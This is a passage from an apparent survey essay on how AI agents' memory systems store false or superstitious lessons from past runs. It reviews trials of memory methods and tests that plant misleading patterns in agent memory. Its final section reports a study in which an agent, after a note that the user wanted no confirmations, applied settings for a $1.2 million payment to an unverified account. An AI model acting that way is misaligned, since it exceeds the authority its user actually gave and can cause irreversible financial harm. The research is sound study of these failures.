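The decision maker can get stuck in a loop. Suppose the hint applies four steps from the goal and the discount γ is 0.9. After following the hint, the decision maker is three steps away. Even if it has learned the rest of the route perfectly, the next correct move is worth 0.9² = 0.81, while going back to the hinted state is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. So it goes back, follows the hint again and returns to the same choice.

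If the hint's value reflected its distance from the goal, it would be 0.9³, or about 0.73. Going back would then be worth only 0.66, and the decision maker would carry on. The very large penalty for a single hint thus depends on a strong assumption about how people value advice. The result is still a useful warning for agent memory, where a memory writer may mark a fragment as a "success" without recording how much it contributed to the task. An agent that treats a successful login as an achievement in itself could log in when the task does not need it.

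Fang, Kim and Yang suggest withholding outside advice until people have some experience of their own. This may not help a language-model agent, because it already has prior knowledge and can often infer a hint's purpose from its wording.

### Late results and partial views

False lessons also have sources other than luck. Lomi, Larsen and Ginsberg (1997), in *Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, simulated a management exercise called the Beer Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide weekly how much beer to order or produce. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5 and eight from then on. An order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, and the beer takes another two to arrive. Each case in stock costs a business $0.50 a week, and each case it owes its customer costs $1.

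Nothing in this system is random, and demand changes only once, yet most players find it almost impossible to control costs. Lomi and colleagues conclude that learning from past success can fail badly even in such a simple setting, because delays and the other businesses' reactions hide the consequences of each decision.

A retailer who orders extra beer in week 5 will receive it in week 9 at the earliest. If the retailer grows impatient and orders still more in week 8, that second order will seem to have caused the delivery in week 9. The retailer learns that large, urgent orders work, and later receives the beer ordered in week 8 as well. Lomi and colleagues quote an earlier simulation by Lounamaa and March, who found that "false lessons are learned as rapidly as true lessons".

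Agents encounter delays like this when a command starts a process in the background. If an agent changes a setting, waits, restarts a service and then sees the error disappear, it will credit the restart, although the setting may only have needed a minute to take effect. Repeating the sequence would not expose the mistake, because it would work every time.

People can also misidentify a cause when they see only part of a causal chain. In *Caught in the Middle of Causality*, Singell describes a failing start-up in which reorganizations made the workflow inefficient, and the inefficient workflow led to poor performance. A manager tracking performance will often notice the workflow but may miss the reorganizations, and so mistake the workflow for the root cause. Singell derives this from assumptions about how people infer causes and does not test it on data. If Singell is right, cutting a trajectory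 into fragments carries a similar risk, because the memory writer may mistake an early event in a fragment for the root cause when the real one came before the cut.

### What failures and narrow escapes can teach

When failures are rare, a short record of success can hide a serious risk. Suppose skipping a safety check causes an accident one time in 100. An organization that skips it 50 times has a 61% chance of having no accident. If it has none, each of those 50 occasions will look like evidence that the check is unnecessary. Some may have been near misses, in which only luck prevented an accident, but the organization will record them as successes unless somebody looks for near misses.

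Levinthal and March expect nuclear safety engineers to become overconfident, because almost none of them ever experiences a disaster. They expect scientists, who rarely experience a major discovery, to underestimate their chances of making one. An agent that skips a backup before changing a database is in the engineers' position. Its memory could hold dozens of successful runs without a backup and no example of a failure that required one.

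Failures small enough to survive can therefore be valuable. Zollo cites a 2002 study by Matthew Hayward in which companies with small losses on earlier acquisitions did better on the next one than companies with earlier gains. This fits the idea that people are more likely to look for mistakes after a small loss than after a gain. However, the losses did not occur at random, so the two groups of companies may have differed in other ways.

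Organizations can also learn the wrong lesson from failure. Levinthal and March describe a failure trap, in which an organization drops a new method after a bad result, tries another and drops that too. Most new ideas are bad, and even good ones tend to do poorly until people have practised them, so the organization may abandon a sound method before giving it a fair trial. Nakayashiki found something similar in language models, some of which took one chance failure of a good tool as a reason to use a worse one.

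Levitt and March propose patience as part of the remedy, because an organization that changes its routines frequently never gathers enough experience with any of them and drifts at random. Levinthal and March add that learning becomes easier if one part of an organization stays the same while another experiments. Similarly, if an agent's memory gains three lessons after every run and its results improve, nobody can tell which lesson was responsible.

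### What an agent's operator can do that a bank cannot

A bank cannot undo a merger and repeat it without the integration manual. It can only compare mergers with different targets in different years, which is why so many explanations for the pattern in Zollo's data remain open. An agent's operator can often use executed replay to compare runs from the same starting state with and without a given step. If logins really succeed 70% of the time whether or not the cache is cleared, then in 200 replayed logins, half of them with the cache cleared, the measured difference will usually be within 13 percentage points of zero. That result would normally rule out a benefit as large as the token's 25 points.

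Some agent tasks, such as negotiating with a supplier, are closer to a merger because nobody can reset them, and a test copy may not behave like a busy live service. Even then, the operator usually has many more cases than the 167 that 29 banks produced in ten years. The operator can also withhold a lesson from a random half of the runs, so that which runs receive it doesn't depend on task difficulty or time of day.

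## Trials in which agents reuse parts of failed runs

Researchers usually test an agent's memory as a whole rather than one lesson at a time. They compare agents that have the memory with agents that don't, and in these comparisons learning from failed runs often helps. It can help most where agents rarely succeed and so have few successes to learn from. An unnecessary step such as clearing a cache takes a few seconds, while an agent that has to rediscover the right tool or the right room may fail the whole run. A memory can therefore contain some superstitious procedures and still raise the success rate, so a higher success rate is poor evidence that it contains none.

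### Directions to goals the agent missed

ECHO, the system that Hu and colleagues tested in simulated grids of rooms, departs further from hindsight experience replay than its name for the idea suggests. After each run it gives a language model three kinds of prompt:

1. The first asks for a short summary of the run, including every object the agent discovered.
2. The second asks which of those objects a later agent might have to pick up.
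3. The third takes one such goal at a time and asks for a route to it from the starting point, using places and objects in the summary.

If the memory already holds a route to the same object, ECHO keeps whichever text is shorter.

Hindsight experience replay uses only goals that the run reached. ECHO requires only that the agent saw the object, and the model then writes a route that no agent has yet followed. Such a lesson depends on what the agent saw and how well the model plans. It is less likely to copy a useless step from the run but may include steps that don't work.

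Hu and colleagues tested 40 of the rewritten routes by giving them to the agent. It reached the goal 34 times, so most of the routes were good enough to follow. In four of the six failures the agent departed from its directions, and in the other two the directions included an impossible step. But the test could not have exposed a pointless detour, because nobody removed steps from the routes or measured how often the agent found the same objects without them.

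In the main trial, an agent running on GPT-4o worked in ten grids, each with four rooms and four objects. In each grid, it received 16 requests to pick up an object and had up to 64 steps per request. With ECHO, it earned 80% more reward than without memory and 42% more than with the next best method. It pulled ahead after three requests.

This setting suits relabelling unusually well. The agent and all the objects returned to the same starting places after every request, so directions that worked once would normally work again. That is close to the deterministic case in which relabelling provably gives the right values. With 16 requests and four objects, each object also came up about four times, so the agent soon had a use for a stored route.

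In the second trial, PeopleJoinQA, the agent had to answer 248 questions by contacting simulated colleagues in five organizations. Reflexion was the most accurate method, although its advice had been too generic to help in the grids, and ECHO was 4.6% behind. ECHO and the success-only method of Wang and colleagues each saved about 1.6 of the roughly eight messages per question. The ranking of the methods varied between organizations.

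The result provides little evidence about relabelling, because ECHO did not change the goal in this trial. It wrote one simplified procedure for the original question, or nothing if the right answer was unclear. A habit of asking colleagues who knew nothing would have raised the message count, so the drop suggests that the memory removed more useless messages than it added.

ECHO's preference for shorter texts can also remove superstitious steps. In the login example, "log in" would replace "clear the cache, then log in" as soon as the model wrote the shorter version, without anyone having to work out that the cache was irrelevant. But the rule would delete a necessary step just as easily. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that an overly short text could block better ones later, though they say this happened very rarely.

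### Separating the effects of different lessons

The experiment in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* shows most clearly what success and failure lessons each contribute. It tested a memory system, DualPM, on four simulated users, each with 200 requests in areas such as email, shopping and music. The agent ran on GPT-5.5 and had to search for suitable tools before it could call them. Each user's requests ran under four conditions: no memory, failure lessons only, success lessons only, and both. The first 20 requests always ran without memory, which left 180 per user, or 720 runs per condition.

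| Lessons in memory | Right tools found | Tool calls that were correct | Turns per run | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| Failure lessons | 81.0% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| Success lessons | 78.7% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| Both | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

All three kinds of memory gave significantly more correct answers than no memory, but the differences in accuracy among the three could easily be due to chance. The other columns show clearer differences. Failure lessons led the agent to find more of the right tools, while success lessons made more of its calls correct and shortened its runs.

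One request for classroom slides called for a fact about the number 42, links on diversity and inclusion, and a definition of "excellent". Without memory, the agent made one vague search, found only a dictionary tool, and invented plausible links. With both kinds of lesson in memory, it searched for each item separately and found tools for all three.

The significance tests assume that the 720 requests were independent, but many runs shared a list of lessons, and each list grew out of the one before. Each condition had only four such series of lists, so a few lucky or unlucky lessons could have affected many runs. The evidence is therefore somewhat weaker than the tests suggest.

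The experiment also doesn't separately test the success lessons from failed runs, because DualPM puts the success lessons from all runs in one list. About 28% of the final answers in the success-only condition were wrong, so a fair number of the lessons may have come from failed runs. Those lessons may have helped, had no effect, or reduced a gain produced by the lessons from successful runs. A fifth condition using only success lessons from successful runs would have addressed this.

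To guard against lucky successes, the prompt for DualPM's memory writer forbids a success lesson that rests only on an inappropriate action that "happened to receive a useful response". It also tells the writer not to claim that one run proves a lesson will work in future. Both instructions are sensible, but the first covers only bad actions with lucky results. Clearing a cache is a reasonable thing to do after a failed login, so a writer could follow the instruction and still store that step even if it didn't fix the login. The instruction also works only if the writer recognises luck when it reads the run.

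This experiment can't show whether the guard worked, because every condition with memory used it and the environment gave valid responses only to correct calls, which left almost no room for luck. The experiment could have detected one sign of superstition, redundant calls, because they lower the share of calls that count as correct. Success lessons raised that share by nearly six points, so on balance they removed more wasted calls than they added, at least where coincidences were rare.

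A failure lesson from a second test environment, where the agent worked with files, has a different weakness. It tells the agent to trust a tool's message that it has copied or deleted a file and to skip checking the folder afterwards. It is based on three occasions when the agent checked after such a message and, in the writer's view, wasted a step. The advice may be sound in that environment, but the message was true all three times, so the evidence doesn't show how useful a check is when the message is false.

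Another part of the work tested whether lessons hold outside the area where the agent learned them. The agent applied lessons from a user who mostly dealt with email and news to requests from one who mostly wanted games and music, and vice versa. Without further updates, the borrowed lessons raised accuracy from 72.0% to 75.0%, compared with 78.0% for lessons from the user's own requests. But the agent took slightly more turns with borrowed lessons than with none (6.4 against 6.2), while the user's own lessons cut the number to 5.6. Success lessons may therefore save turns only when new requests resemble those the agent learned from, although the differences are small.

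DualPM also did well against other systems on EvoMemBench, a benchmark for agent memory. Across four kinds of tool use, it completed 69.8% of tasks, compared with 45.0% for the same model without memory. Ouyang and colleagues' system, which also learns from failures, reached 68.5%, and Wang and colleagues' system, which stores only successes, reached 54.5%. These results suggest that learning from failures helps, but the systems differ in many other ways, including how they write and retrieve their lessons.

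### Tips from parts of a run

Fang and colleagues at IBM compared tips from subtasks with tips from whole runs. Their agent used GPT-4.1 and worked in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps for shopping, music and payments. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, usually with three variants each, and a scenario counts as complete only if the agent completes every variant.

| Source of tips | Method of choosing tips for a task | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed |
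|---|---|---|---|
| No tips | – | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| Subtasks | A language model | 73.2% | 64.3% |
| Subtasks | Similarity of wording | 73.8% | 57.1% |
| Whole runs | Similarity of wording | 72.0% | 62.5% |

Tips of every kind helped on these new tasks. Scenario completion improved most on the hardest scenarios, where subtask tips chosen by a language model raised it from 19.1% to 47.6%. It is less clear whether dividing runs into subtasks is better. With the same method of choosing tips, agents given subtask tips completed three more of the test set's 168 tasks than agents given tips from whole runs, but three fewer of its 56 scenarios.

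A language model reads the record and traces each result back through the agent's decisions to find its causes. This can reveal some waste. In one example, an agent removes items from a shopping cart one at a time although a single command would empty it, and the system writes a tip to use that command. The command is on the list of available commands, so the tip doesn't depend on a guess that it exists.

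Recoveries are harder because the model has to explain why a correction worked, which assumes that it did. Fang and colleagues did not rerun the recoveries without the supposed correction. AppWorld's automatic checks examine the final state of the apps, so a superstitious tip that added a harmless call would not have lowered any score in the table.

### Checking the new goal

A system that gives a failed run a new goal can at least check that the run matches that goal. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) uses language models as judges for this check. The method changes only the goal, not the recorded actions. It uses the results to train a model's weights, so it is closer to the original hindsight experience replay than to a written memory.

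The process has four stages. A first model discards runs with serious errors, such as invented observations. A second lists what the agent achieved, and GPT-4o-mini then writes a new request that the run would satisfy. Qwen2.5-72B independently checks that the record supports every part of that request. If both models are confident enough, the last stage turns the run into training data.

Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and tested the trained models on 200 other tasks there. The judges accepted 71.5% of the failures. The results for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, were:

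| Training data | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| The failed runs with their original goals | 13.9% |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
| Failed runs with random goals | 20.4% |
| Failed runs with new goals that both judges accepted | 26.5% |

Across four models and two benchmarks, training on relabelled failures as well as successes scored 7.6 to 11.4 points higher than training on successes alone. These gains are probably the strongest quantitative evidence for reusing failures. However, relabelling failures with random goals also beat training on successes alone, by 2.6 points, so part of the gain may not depend on the new goal being correct. Relabelling all 3,000 runs cost $2.98.

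Three people also checked samples of the relabelled runs. Of the runs accepted by one judging model, 5.9% did not properly demonstrate their new goal, compared with 2.9% when two models judged. When Ding removed the confidence requirement, that share rose to 15.0% and success fell from 26.5% to 22.3%. Bad labels therefore lowered success, but training still worked with a good many of them.

The judges check whether the run fits the new goal, not whether each step contributed to it. For example, one user in the paper wanted a list of a software project's open issues that nobody had updated for 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered them by date, got the eight that somebody had updated recently, and reported that none were out of date. By those numbers, the user wanted the other three.

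The new request was for all open issues, with their labels and dates. Both judges accepted it because the agent had retrieved all 11 at one point. But the run still includes the date filter and ends with a report of eight issues. A model that learned from this run alone would filter by date without being asked and leave out three results.

Training on thousands of runs dilutes a single mistake of this kind, but it would not dilute a recurring pattern. In about 31% of the WebArena failures, the agent broke one of the user's conditions. Relabelling often drops such a condition from the request but leaves the steps that served it in the run. These runs still brought some of the largest gains, so the leftover steps did too little harm to cancel the benefit. Ding measured success and not wasted steps, so harmless leftover steps would not have appeared in the results.

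Ding also proves that, with a perfect judge, every accepted run correctly demonstrates its new goal. This guarantee is limited, because a perfect judge would also accept every relabelled random jump in Blier and Ollivier's counterexample.

### Running the new task

Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) add a stronger check in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*. Their system, BREW, also has a model write a new task to fit what the agent did in a failed run, but the agent then attempts the new task from the beginning. The memory writer draws lessons from this second run. About half of the failures turn into successes.

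In the login example, the new task might be simply to log in. Provided the agent doesn't clear the cache before its first attempt, three things can happen:

- In 70% of reruns it gets in at once, and the record contains no cache step.
- In 21% it fails, clears the cache and gets in, which repeats the coincidence.
- In 9% it fails twice.

In more than three quarters of the successful reruns, the agent would therefore log in without clearing the cache. A single rerun can't prove that the step is useless, but it often gives the memory writer a record of the agent logging in without it. This protection is incomplete because BREW also draws lessons from the original failed run, and it would disappear if the agent cleared the cache every time.

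The results with and without relabelling were:

| Test | No memory | BREW without relabelling | BREW with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use (OSWorld), with o3 | 53.3% | 56.8% | 61.7% |
| Computer use (OSWorld), with GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 65.8% | 68.3% |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 56.6% | 59.1% | 62.5% |
| Spreadsheets (SpreadsheetBench) | 44.3% | 46.8% | 48.5% |

Relabelling improved every result, and in the first row it accounts for more than half of the gain from memory. However, only about ten OSWorld runs went through the process. Relabelling also gave the system extra runs to learn from and required about 40% more model calls while the memory was built. Kirtania and colleagues did not compare it with ten extra runs on ordinary tasks, so the benefit may come partly from having more runs to learn from.

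As a further safeguard, BREW writes several versions of each document in its memory and scores them, half on whether agents succeed at a separate set of tasks and half on how easily the system retrieves the document when it is relevant. A version with harmful advice should score lower. Two login guides that differ only in the cache step would score the same on average, because the step doesn't affect success and the score doesn't include run length. Kirtania and colleagues measured run length separately and found that memory shortened runs by 14 to 23 steps in some OSWorld applications where it barely changed the success rate. The memory as a whole was clearly not filling runs with useless steps, but individual ones could still have survived in it.

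### Reasons to leave failures out

Some designers restrict learning to successful runs because a failure has too many possible causes. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InfoMem*, make this argument about a different kind of memory, the notes that a model keeps while it reads one long document in pieces. They train the model to take better notes and reward it for

gain = (1/n) × [log P(answer | question, notes) − log P(answer | question)]

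Here "answer" means the correct answer, and n is its length in tokens, the word pieces that a model processes. The gain is positive if the notes make the correct answer more likely.

The model receives this reward only when its own final answer is right. Han and colleagues reason that in a failed run, the quality of the notes is hard to separate from mistakes in selecting evidence or writing the answer. When they also rewarded notes from failed runs, or rewarded only those, accuracy rose at first but collapsed partway through training. Training remained stable when they rewarded only notes from successful runs.

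This warning applies only indirectly to written lessons. The experiments used a very small model and 512 training questions, and the notes were used for a single question instead of later tasks. The collapse may also have happened because giving some reward for failed runs weakens the incentive to answer correctly. The result therefore doesn't show that failed runs contain nothing worth keeping. The formula makes the right kind of comparison, since useless notes would have a gain near zero. But it scores the notes as a whole, so it would miss one useless line among several good ones.

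Cao and colleagues' results are closer to the practice in question, and they favour storing lessons only from successes. This partly conflicts with the gains from DualPM and BREW. The amount of checking may explain the difference, since BREW reruns its failures.

Another approach keeps the failed run but leaves out the reason it failed. ECHO's prompt for a new route includes the summary and the new goal, but no question about what went wrong. Ding's prompt forbids any reference to the original request in the new one. Ouyang and colleagues instead have the memory writer first think about why a run failed.

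A forward-looking prompt keeps false diagnoses out of memory, which is useful because Nakayashiki found that models turned a chance failure into advice against the better tool. But it also removes a clue that a fragment may have contributed to the failure. If a deployment fails because the agent logged in to the wrong account, a writer that considers the failure may notice the mistake, while one that only looks for reusable achievements sees a successful login and records how to repeat it. A later agent that reads these directions has no particular reason to doubt them, because nothing shows that they came from a failed run.

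### Continuing the same run with and without memory

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Only When Needed*, come closer to testing whether stored advice has any effect. Their agent decides for itself when to consult its memory. During training, whenever it does so, the system also returns to the same point in the run and lets the agent continue without the memory. It then compares the two continuations:

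Δ = (R_with − R_without) + λ × (T_without − T_with) / T_without

R is the reward from the environment, T is the number of steps in the run, and λ sets how much speed matters. The agent receives a bonus for consulting its memory if Δ is positive and a penalty if Δ is negative. Unlike a plain success rate, this measure can count against a useless step, because the step makes the run longer.

Suppose the memory contains only the cache lesson, each continuation allows one login attempt, and success matters more than one extra step. In 58% of pairs, the attempts with and without the memory have the same result, and the agent receives a penalty because clearing the cache took longer. It also receives a penalty in the 21% of pairs where only the attempt without the memory works. In the remaining 21%, only the attempt with the memory works, and the agent receives a bonus by luck. Over many pairs,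 penalties outnumber bonuses by nearly four to one, so the agent should learn not to look the lesson up.

With a small Qwen model, the method completed 73.5% of tasks in SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, compared with 55.5% for the best alternative. In ALFWorld, the figures were 71.3% and 68.7%. Training changed the model's weights as well as its memory, so these gains don't measure the value of the stored lessons.

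The comparison also treats everything the agent retrieves at once as one set, which can include facts, past episodes and several pieces of advice. A useless lesson retrieved with a useful one would share its bonus. Cai and colleagues then raise the priority of entries retrieved in runs with improved results, so agents could become more likely to retrieve the useless lesson again.

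## Trials in which stored lessons mislead agents

A memory can raise an agent's overall success rate and still make it fail some tasks it used to solve. If the agent solves ten new tasks but fails five old ones, the overall rate reflects only the net gain of five. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* counts the two effects separately. The researchers, mostly at KAIST in South Korea, tested several kinds of memory in five simulated settings: household chores, science experiments, crafting in Minecraft, everyday apps and a shop's customer service.

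### Tasks gained and tasks lost

Their agent, which ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first attempted each test task three times without memory. The researchers took the majority result as B, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent then attempted the task three times with each kind of memory. If M is the result of one such attempt, then

Gain = P(M = 1 | B = 0)

Regression = P(M = 0 | B = 1)

Gain is how often an agent with memory succeeds on tasks it usually fails without memory, and regression is how often it fails on tasks it usually solves without memory.

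Some Regression would occur even if the memory had no effect. An agent that solves a task on 90% of tries will nearly always succeed in most of its first three attempts, but it will still fail about one later attempt in ten. To measure this effect, the researchers ran three more attempts without memory and scored them as if the agent had used a memory. Regression was 9.7%. Without this baseline, someone who saw an agent with memory fail 10% of previously solved tasks would blame the memory for failures that were probably due to chance.

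One of the memories consisted of up to three short lessons from each earlier run, successful or failed. Its Regression was 6.5%, below the rate expected from chance alone. Some of its lessons may still have done harm, because a useful memory also prevents accidental failures, which can offset the failures it causes. For example, if a memory halves accidental failures from 10% to 5% of attempts but causes new failures in another 2%, its Regression would be about 7%, still below the original 10%.

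### Why agents failed tasks they could solve

To look for such lessons, the researchers collected 355 failed runs in which the agent used memory, all on tasks it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful run without memory, found the first step where the two diverged, and assigned a cause. It could attribute the failure to memory only if the agent's reasoning referred to a stored item, or if the agent followed an item's steps and therefore diverged from the run without memory.

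| Cause according to the judge | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The stored item was wrong | 70 | 20% |
| A sound item, applied outside its scope | 41 | 12% |
| A sound item, misread or stretched | 45 | 13% |
| A sound item, although the memory held a better one | 28 | 8% |
| No link to memory | 171 | 48% |

In 52% of the failures, then, the judge found that the agent had gone wrong by following something in its memory.

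Many of the wrong items are probably simply false lessons, and a careful reader of the trajectory could catch them. In one household task, the agent had to look at a vase under a desk lamp. According to a rule in its memory, such tasks end once the lamp is on and the object is beside it. The agent turned on the lamp next to the vase and declared the task done, but the task also required it to hold the vase. One of the runs behind the rule contradicted it. In that run, a pencil lay beside the lit lamp for several turns, and the task ended only when the agent picked the pencil up.

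A misgeneralized procedure is a stored lesson applied outside its scope. In one case, a user asked the agent to do what a friend, Ronald, had requested in a text message. Ronald wanted some socks from Amazon and a payment request for the total. The agent did both. It then applied a stored lesson about answering contacts who ask for information and sent Ronald a confirmation. The automatic check allowed no new phone messages, so this unnecessary step caused a run that would otherwise have succeeded to fail. A real user might not have minded the extra message.

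The table has no row for superstitious procedures, and the design would miss most of them. A useless step is counted only if it does damage, for instance by using up limited time. Clearing a cache before each login rarely makes a task fail, so a memory full of such steps might add nothing to the 355 cases. The judge's instructions include an example from a science simulation, in which a lesson advised caution in interpreting a light bulb. The agent read the bulb correctly but kept looking for faults in the circuit until its time ran out. The judge would class that lesson as wrong, so the 70 wrong items may include some superstitions.

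Systems that learned only from successful runs still stored wrong items. ExpeL, which maintains a list of rules and revises it after each success, accounted for 31 of the 70 wrong items. The workflows of Wang and colleagues, which also came only from successes, accounted for two, although agents applied workflows outside their scope in 11 cases. Part of the difference may be that a workflow mostly lists steps the agent took, while a rule adds a claim about why they worked.

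These shares are based on one model's reading of what the agent wrote. An agent can follow a lesson without mentioning it, or cite a lesson for something it would have done anyway. The researchers did not test whether the suspect item caused the failure by deleting it and rerunning the task. The large group with no link to memory is about what one would expect if many of the 355 failures happened by chance.

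### Linking each lesson to its source

The researchers' own system, WikiTrace, is meant to prevent such failures by keeping the evidence behind each lesson. It links each lesson to a summary of why the original run succeeded or failed, and to the full trajectory. The agent starts with all the lessons and is instructed to open the source when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and again whenever an action fails.

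With these links, Regression fell from 6.5% to 4.5%. The agent's average score was 90.2, compared with 87.0 for the same lessons without links and 79.5 without memory. Failures that the judge traced to wrong or misapplied items fell from 26 to 13. In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent with links looked up the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked and completed the task. The agent without links followed the wrong lesson and failed.

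Reading the sources may not explain the whole improvement. Runs in which the agent never opened a source also scored higher than the matching runs without links, by 0.6 to 12.4 points depending on the setting and difficulty. In those runs, the agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. WikiTrace includes instructions that encourage doubt about the lessons and lists the three most similar past runs at the start. Either could help even if the agent opens nothing. A version with the same instructions but no sources would have separated the effects.

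Still, the sources seem to help most when an action has failed or the agent doubts a lesson. When the agent opened a source for one of those reasons, it led the version without links by 10.4 points, compared with 3.7 points when it was only checking or curious. The agent chose when to look, so the two groups of runs may differ in other ways.

If the invented cache lesson linked to its source run, a reader could see that the agent had also tried again and that the deployment later failed, both of which the lesson leaves out. The source run still could not show what would have happened without clearing the cache. But WikiTrace lets the agent search all past runs, which it collected before any memory existed. Most of them would show agents logging in on the first attempt without clearing the cache. An agent that thought to search for those runs could compare them with the source run.

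### False links planted in memory

A past run may also contain a real pattern that is not causal. *The Trap of Trajectory* tests three ways this can happen.

The simplest is a recorded confounder, a shared cause that appears in the data. In the microwave example, that cause is the task type. An agent that goes to the microwave whenever a retrieved run mentions one will do well until it gets a task that doesn't need a microwave. Since the task type is recorded, a careful reader could compare runs of the same type and see that the mention makes no difference.

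A hidden confounder is a shared cause that nobody recorded. For example, better agents might both explore rooms in a spiral and succeed more often. If the memory contains the spirals but not the quality of the agents, spiralling will look like the cause of their success, and rereading the memory would not correct the mistake.

A collider works differently, because the false link comes from the choice of which runs to keep. Suppose a memory keeps only quick deployments. In this invented case, a deployment is quick if the agent logs in with a token or if the platform is quiet. Each is true half of the time, independently of the other. Out of 100 deployments, the memory keeps 75:

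| | Quiet platform | Busy platform |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 25 kept | 25 kept |
| Password | 25 kept | 25 discarded |

In the stored runs, all of the password logins and half of the token logins happened on a quiet platform. A reader could conclude that agents choose the password when the platform is quiet, although the choice was unrelated to traffic. A memory that keeps only successful runs selects in the same way, so it can create misleading links like this one even if every record is accurate.

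The researchers planted patterns of all three kinds in the records of four memory systems and measured how often agents relied on them. These are the results in ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks, for agents running on Qwen3.6-27B:

| Memory system | Accuracy on ordinary tasks | Reliance on a recorded confounder | Reliance on a hidden confounder | Reliance on a collider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
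| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% | 15.8% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% | 33.2% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% | 37.6% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% | 41.5% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% | 45.8% |

AriGraph, the system that helped most on ordinary tasks, also made agents rely most on the planted patterns. The researchers think this is because a system that is good at finding relevant records is just as good at finding misleading ones.

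Comparing the agent with one that has no memory exaggerates the danger, because the researchers planted the patterns only in the memory. A fairer control would have been an agent with an equally full memory but no planted patterns. The figures show that agents readily use such patterns once they are in memory, but they don't measure how often a memory writer would put them there.

The labels also limit what the figures mean. To decide which links were false, the researchers ran the PC algorithm, a statistical method, on recorded expert runs, including 1,200 from ALFWorld. It draws possible causal links between variables and removes those that disappear when other variables are held constant. For example, visiting the fridge first had a correlation of 0.62 with success overall, but only 0.03 among tasks of the same type. As a further check, they replayed edited runs in the two simulated environments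 that allowed it and had a language model rewrite the records for the other two.

Nobody can hold a hidden confounder constant, so they used a measurable stand-in for those links. This makes the labels least certain for the pattern on which the agents in the table did worst.

Some test questions are also about prediction instead of cause. One is whether a task will succeed, given that the agent visited the fridge first, and the test counts "yes" as the mistaken answer. With a correlation of 0.62, "yes" is a reasonable guess for anyone who doesn't know the type of task. It is a mistake if the agent knows the type and ignores it, or if it starts visiting the fridge in order to succeed.

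An agent that did so would be following a superstitious procedure, since the visit would not have helped in the runs where the pattern arose. The benchmark therefore resembles the cache lesson more closely than the other trials do, but its patterns come from shared causes and selective storage, while the cache lesson comes from luck in a single run.

The researchers' remedy, CAMEL, takes the numerical form of each stored record and subtracts the average of records written in the same situation, leaving what is particular to that record. It also chooses which records to keep by how much they differ from those already stored, regardless of whether the run succeeded. For G-Memory in ALFWorld, with the agent running on Llama 4, accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 83.4% to 91.0% and reliance on hidden confounders fell from 57.6% to 38.3%, which means the agent still followed more than a third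 of the planted hidden patterns.

### A procedure tied to the wrong word

Memory can mislead a model even when every stored example is correct. In *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave small language models a few solved problems as a memory and then changed one feature of the next question. In one set of arithmetic problems, the word "Tuesday" always came with an instruction to double a total. The new question also mentioned Tuesday but explicitly set the doubling aside and asked only for the total, which was 61. Llama-3.2-3B answered 122, even though it also identified 61 as the correct answer in the same response.

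A similar mistake occurred in problems about journeys. The stored examples used the word "arriving" when they asked how much time was left, but the new question asked for the travel time. The model worked out the correct answer, 8, then continued with the calculation from the examples and answered 17.

More examples made this worse. On another question from the Tuesday set, the model correctly answered 50 with one to eight stored examples, but answered 100 with 12 or more. Tran and colleagues found the same general trend across their arithmetic problems. Extra examples usually help a learner separate real causes from coincidences, but only if the examples vary. Here every added example again paired Tuesday with doubling, so the model had no contrasting case to learn from.

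Doubling was the right procedure in the stored problems, so this is a misgeneralized procedure, not a superstitious one. The cue that triggered it was irrelevant. The opposite mistake occurred in a set of programming tasks, where the memory correctly showed which version of a library to use, but the model sometimes reverted to a command it knew from training. In that case, more examples helped it stick to the right version.

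Tran and colleagues also tried to detect such mistakes before the model answers, using its hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed from the text so far. They measure

drift(q′) = (1/N) Σ [ h(M₋ᵢ + q′) − h(M₋ᵢ + qᵢ) ]

Here q′ is the new question and N is the number of stored examples. M₋ᵢ is the memory without example i, qᵢ is that example's question, and h is the hidden state just before the answer. The drift measures how far and in which direction the new question moves the model from its usual state for this memory. If the question requires a different procedure and the hidden state barely moves in that direction, the method predicts a mistake.

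For arithmetic questions that kept a misleading cue, the drift measure ranked a mistaken case above a sound one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking by the model's confidence in its answer succeeded 53% of the time. In a pair of programming questions, the model was 96% confident both when it was right and when it was wrong. An operator who asks a model whether it is sure about a stored lesson may therefore learn little. The drift measure requires access to the model's internals, which the companies behind most leading models do not provide.

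These tests used very small models and gave them worked examples instead of written lessons. A current frontier model would be unlikely to double a total after reading an instruction not to. Evidence that stronger models also apply memories too widely comes from a different kind of task.

### Notes that are too broad and readings that are too broad

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the agent received that note and a task with much higher stakes.

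Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Its later task was to apply the settings for a payment run that would have sent about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The agent questioned the account in all ten trials without the note, but applied the settings in all ten trials with it.

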